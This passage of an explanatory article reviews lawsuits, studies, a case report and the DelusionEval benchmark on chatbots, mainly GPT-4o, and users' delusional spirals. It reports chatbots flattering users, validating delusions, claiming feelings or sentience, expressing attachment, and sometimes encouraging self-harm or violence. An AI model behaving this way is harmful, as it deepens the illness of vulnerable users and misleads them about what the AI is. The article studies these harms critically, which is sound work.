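Even an accurate count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because some users have a psychotic illness that began years before chatbots existed and would show signs of it whatever the chatbot said. Brisson's team found the Human Line's 240 cases by searching for people who blamed a chatbot. The cases are therefore not a statistical sample of the hundreds of thousands of users in OpenAI's data, although Patriquin describes them as a small sample of that group.

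In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and another legal group filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had caused delusions, breakdowns and suicides. The Human Line had referred one of the plaintiffs, Brooks, to the lawyers. OpenAI called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that more suits followed and that the courts have grouped many of them into one coordinated proceeding.

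On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued as well. Their main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. Proving this depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew, rather than on what caused one person's breakdown. All of these filings contain allegations, not findings.

Private plaintiffs have to address earlier illness directly. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it. His diagnosis makes it harder to establish what would have happened without the chatbot, but it doesn't defeat a claim that the chatbot made him worse.

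### What 185 accounts contain

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), psychiatric researchers at King's College London analysed responses to the Human Line's web form from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026. A university ethics committee approved the work, and the Human Line removed identifying details before sharing the responses. The researchers excluded 52 of the 237 responses, including duplicates and accounts with too little detail. That left 95 from people describing themselves and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

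Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account and judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 (55%). In 47 of those 102, the person believed the AI was conscious. Across all the accounts, 39 people went into hospital and 31 lost a job. Four relatives or friends described a death by suicide.

The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 accounts that described delusions. The true number may be higher, because raters could record validation only if the writer mentioned it, and a writer such as a worried parent may never have seen the conversation. Only three of the 185 accounts described a chatbot challenging what the person believed.

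The raters often disagreed about delusions. They chose the same code for 71% of the accounts, but two people who coded at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For delusions, the raters agreed on 71% of accounts. Kappa was 0.52, meaning they achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance, which implies that chance agreement was about 39%. They differed on about 54 accounts, and Hamilton Morrin, the lead author, decided those. Some differences may have been slight, because the options included "possibly mentioned" as well as "present". Still, another psychiatrist could have reached a noticeably different total from 102. Brief accounts written months later often don't say how firmly someone held a belief or whether they ever doubted it.

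First-hand and second-hand accounts also differed a great deal.

| Coded as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |

People in the middle of a delusion often can't recognise it, so a relative may notice things the person would leave out. Relatives may also write mainly about the most severe cases. The form's wording probably affected their answers too, since it asked them directly whether the person had isolated themselves.

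The last row is the most misleading because the form for relatives never asked about earlier diagnoses. The 9% includes only cases where someone volunteered one, so the overall figure of 32% is too low. Among people who described themselves, more than half had any earlier diagnosis, but only eight of the 95 reported a psychotic disorder.

Fewer than half of the accounts gave a date, and in those that did, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, which it soon withdrew, and let ChatGPT remember earlier chats. They accept that the pattern may simply reflect growing use. The form also opened in August, when events from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

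Brisson, who co-wrote the study, runs a group that wants to make AI companies change their products. He helped prepare the data and review the paper, but the King's researchers did the coding. Morrin and Thomas Pollak, the senior author, have funding from OpenAI for unrelated mental health research. All three disclosed these interests. Readers can ask for the coded data, but the accounts are private, so few outsiders can check whether the raters read them fairly.

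### Nineteen people's conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, which show what the chatbots wrote to them. Some of these people answered the researchers' own survey. Others shared their logs through the Human Line, which removed their names first. Journalists referred a few more after their reporting had corroborated events described in the logs, so newsrooms had partly vetted those cases before the researchers received them.

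The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them from conversations with GPT-4o. The team, which included a psychiatrist, defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model then labelled every message. To test it, the researchers labelled 560 examples themselves, and the model matched their majority view 78% of the time. They also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, so relying on the model alone would have overstated the number of violent messages by more than half.

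More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or affirmed their ideas. About 21% implied that the chatbot was sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts. The introduction and a chart give a third of cases, but a passage in the results gives 17%. The lower figure looks like a mix-up, because the chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which chatbots *discouraged* violence.

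Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Affection from a chatbot may keep people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot may talk longer.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 contained them. They also did not compare these logs with those of people who came to no harm, so it is unclear whether ordinary users get just as much flattery. They say their categories can't separate delusional conversations from others. Their funding included a gift from OpenAI and free use of models from OpenAI and Google.

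### One patient in detail

Pierre and colleagues, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, had a full clinical history, which both of the larger studies lacked. Their patient, Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. After 36 hours awake on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

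She kept asking through another sleepless night. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and wrote, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could communicate with him. Doctors treated her with antipsychotic drugs, and the delusion was gone when she went home after seven days.

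Her delusion returned three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She was using ChatGPT heavily again, though she found the newer GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate". After losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and spent three days in hospital.

Pierre and colleagues give evidence both for and against ChatGPT's role in the delusions. In the log, ChatGPT helped build the first delusion, which a television or radio that features in a patient's beliefs cannot do. But the second delusion arose largely without its encouragement. Ms. A also had other risk factors, including lack of sleep, the stimulant, a history of depression and what she called a longstanding tendency to magical thinking. Her doctors knew about these only because they had taken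 a careful history. They suspect that some people whom newspapers described as having no psychiatric problems had similar risks that nobody had looked for.

### Whether newer models do better

OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version, which was hard to assess without testing old and new models in the same situation. The chat logs made such a test possible. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people's logs, usually about 20 messages long. Each model received the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, and another model judged whether that reply showed any of 16 behaviours. Later turns used the original log instead of the model's reply, so every model faced the same messages.

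| Share of replies with the behaviour | Original chats | GPT-4o, retested | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62% | 36% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Personal attachment to the user | 67% | 36% | 11% |
| Helping with harm | 12% | 7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o also wrote most of the original replies, so the difference between the first two columns doesn't show progress. The researchers deliberately chose the worst stretches, and a new reply generated at the same point will usually be less extreme. The live product also had hidden instructions and a memory, which the test left out. The fall from 50% for GPT-4o to 16% for GPT-5.4 is a fairer measure of improvement. It supports OpenAI's statement that later versions respond better, though 16% is still high for people in this condition.

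Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o had done worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and a version of Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70% of its replies. Longer conversations were also riskier. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A company that tests only short exchanges could miss the risks of long conversations like Brooks's.

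*DelusionEval*, which OpenAI and Google helped fund, measures what chatbots write, not what happens to the people who read it. It also draws on only 18 people's conversations, so a good score is weak evidence that a model is safe for everyone else.

### Coincidence and the missing comparison

Everyone in the support group's data had already blamed a chatbot, or had a relative who did. Because of this self-selection, the data can't show the true rate or rule out coincidence. If 30 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unconnected with chatbots, there would be 240,000 such episodes among 800 million users. Many of those people would be talking to a chatbot as they became ill, and some would build their delusions around it. That group alone could produce a few hundred reports, even if chatbots had no effect.

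The logs make pure coincidence harder to believe, because they show chatbots giving users reassurance and new material for their delusions when a friend might have objected. But the logs can't show how many people would have become ill anyway, or would have recovered sooner with a less agreeable chatbot.

The sources also overlap. Brooks is the subject of news stories, a plaintiff, a founding member of the support group and its first employee. Moore's team thanks him and Brisson for putting the researchers in touch with participants. One person's experience could therefore appear in a newspaper, a lawsuit and two academic papers, and readers could mistake these for four independent confirmations.

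Researchers in Denmark searched psychiatrists' case notes instead of relying on the support group. Moore and colleagues report that the researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. These patients had not volunteered for a study of chatbot harm, which reduces one kind of self-selection. But chatbot use appears in the notes only if a doctor thinks to ask about it, and a search for harm provides no comparison group.

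A better study would compare people with new psychosis with similar people who stayed well, using chat logs from before the first symptoms. The timing is essential because someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night. Suppose 40 of 200 patients had used chatbots heavily in the month before entering hospital, compared with 20 of 200 similar people who stayed well. Heavy use would seem to double the risk. But if half of those 40 patients had become heavy users only after their symptoms began, the difference would disappear.

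Companies hold most of the logs such a study needs, and Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. A fair study would count benefits too. In the forum debate *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, one participant complained that people often mention suicides linked to chatbots but never mention a study in which 3% of the users interviewed said, unprompted, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. Another pointed out that the study's data came from late 2021, before ChatGPT. If chatbots save some people and harm others, both facts matter to a regulator.

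Clinicians now claim that chatbots have repeatedly validated the delusions of people who went on to suffer serious harm, which is a narrower claim than the one in the early headlines. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and say the findings establish neither prevalence nor cause. Brisson, Brooks and the journalists supplied the cases, logs and contacts, without which the academics would have had little to study. The academics added reusable definitions, published rates of disagreement and clarified what is still unknown.

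### The dispute over the name

Newspapers usually call the phenomenon "AI psychosis", a term many clinicians dislike. One objection is that psychosis covers more than most of these reports describe. Morrin's raters found hallucinations in only six of the 185 accounts. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

The label can also suggest that AI causes the illness. Pierre and colleagues write "AI-associated psychosis" instead, and try to distinguish new illness from existing illness that a chatbot worsened. They also consider whether the coverage is partly a moral panic. Patients have long worked new technology into their delusions, and psychiatrists were describing imaginary "influencing machines" by 1919. The counterargument is that chatbots, unlike those machines, can respond to patients and affirm their delusions.

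One argument for keeping the word "psychosis" is that "delusions" would understate what happened to Ms. A, who was also agitated and disorganised and whose doctors diagnosed psychosis. A familiar name also helps people recognise their own experience and seek help, as James did when he read about Brooks.

Members of the Human Line mostly talk about "spirals". People who would never describe themselves as psychotic may use the word, but it covers everything from an unhealthy attachment to a stay in a locked ward. Researchers will leave out many of the people who filled in the group's form if they count only diagnosed psychosis, and will include people who were never ill if they count every spiral. Their estimates of how common the problem is could differ many times over because of this choice alone.
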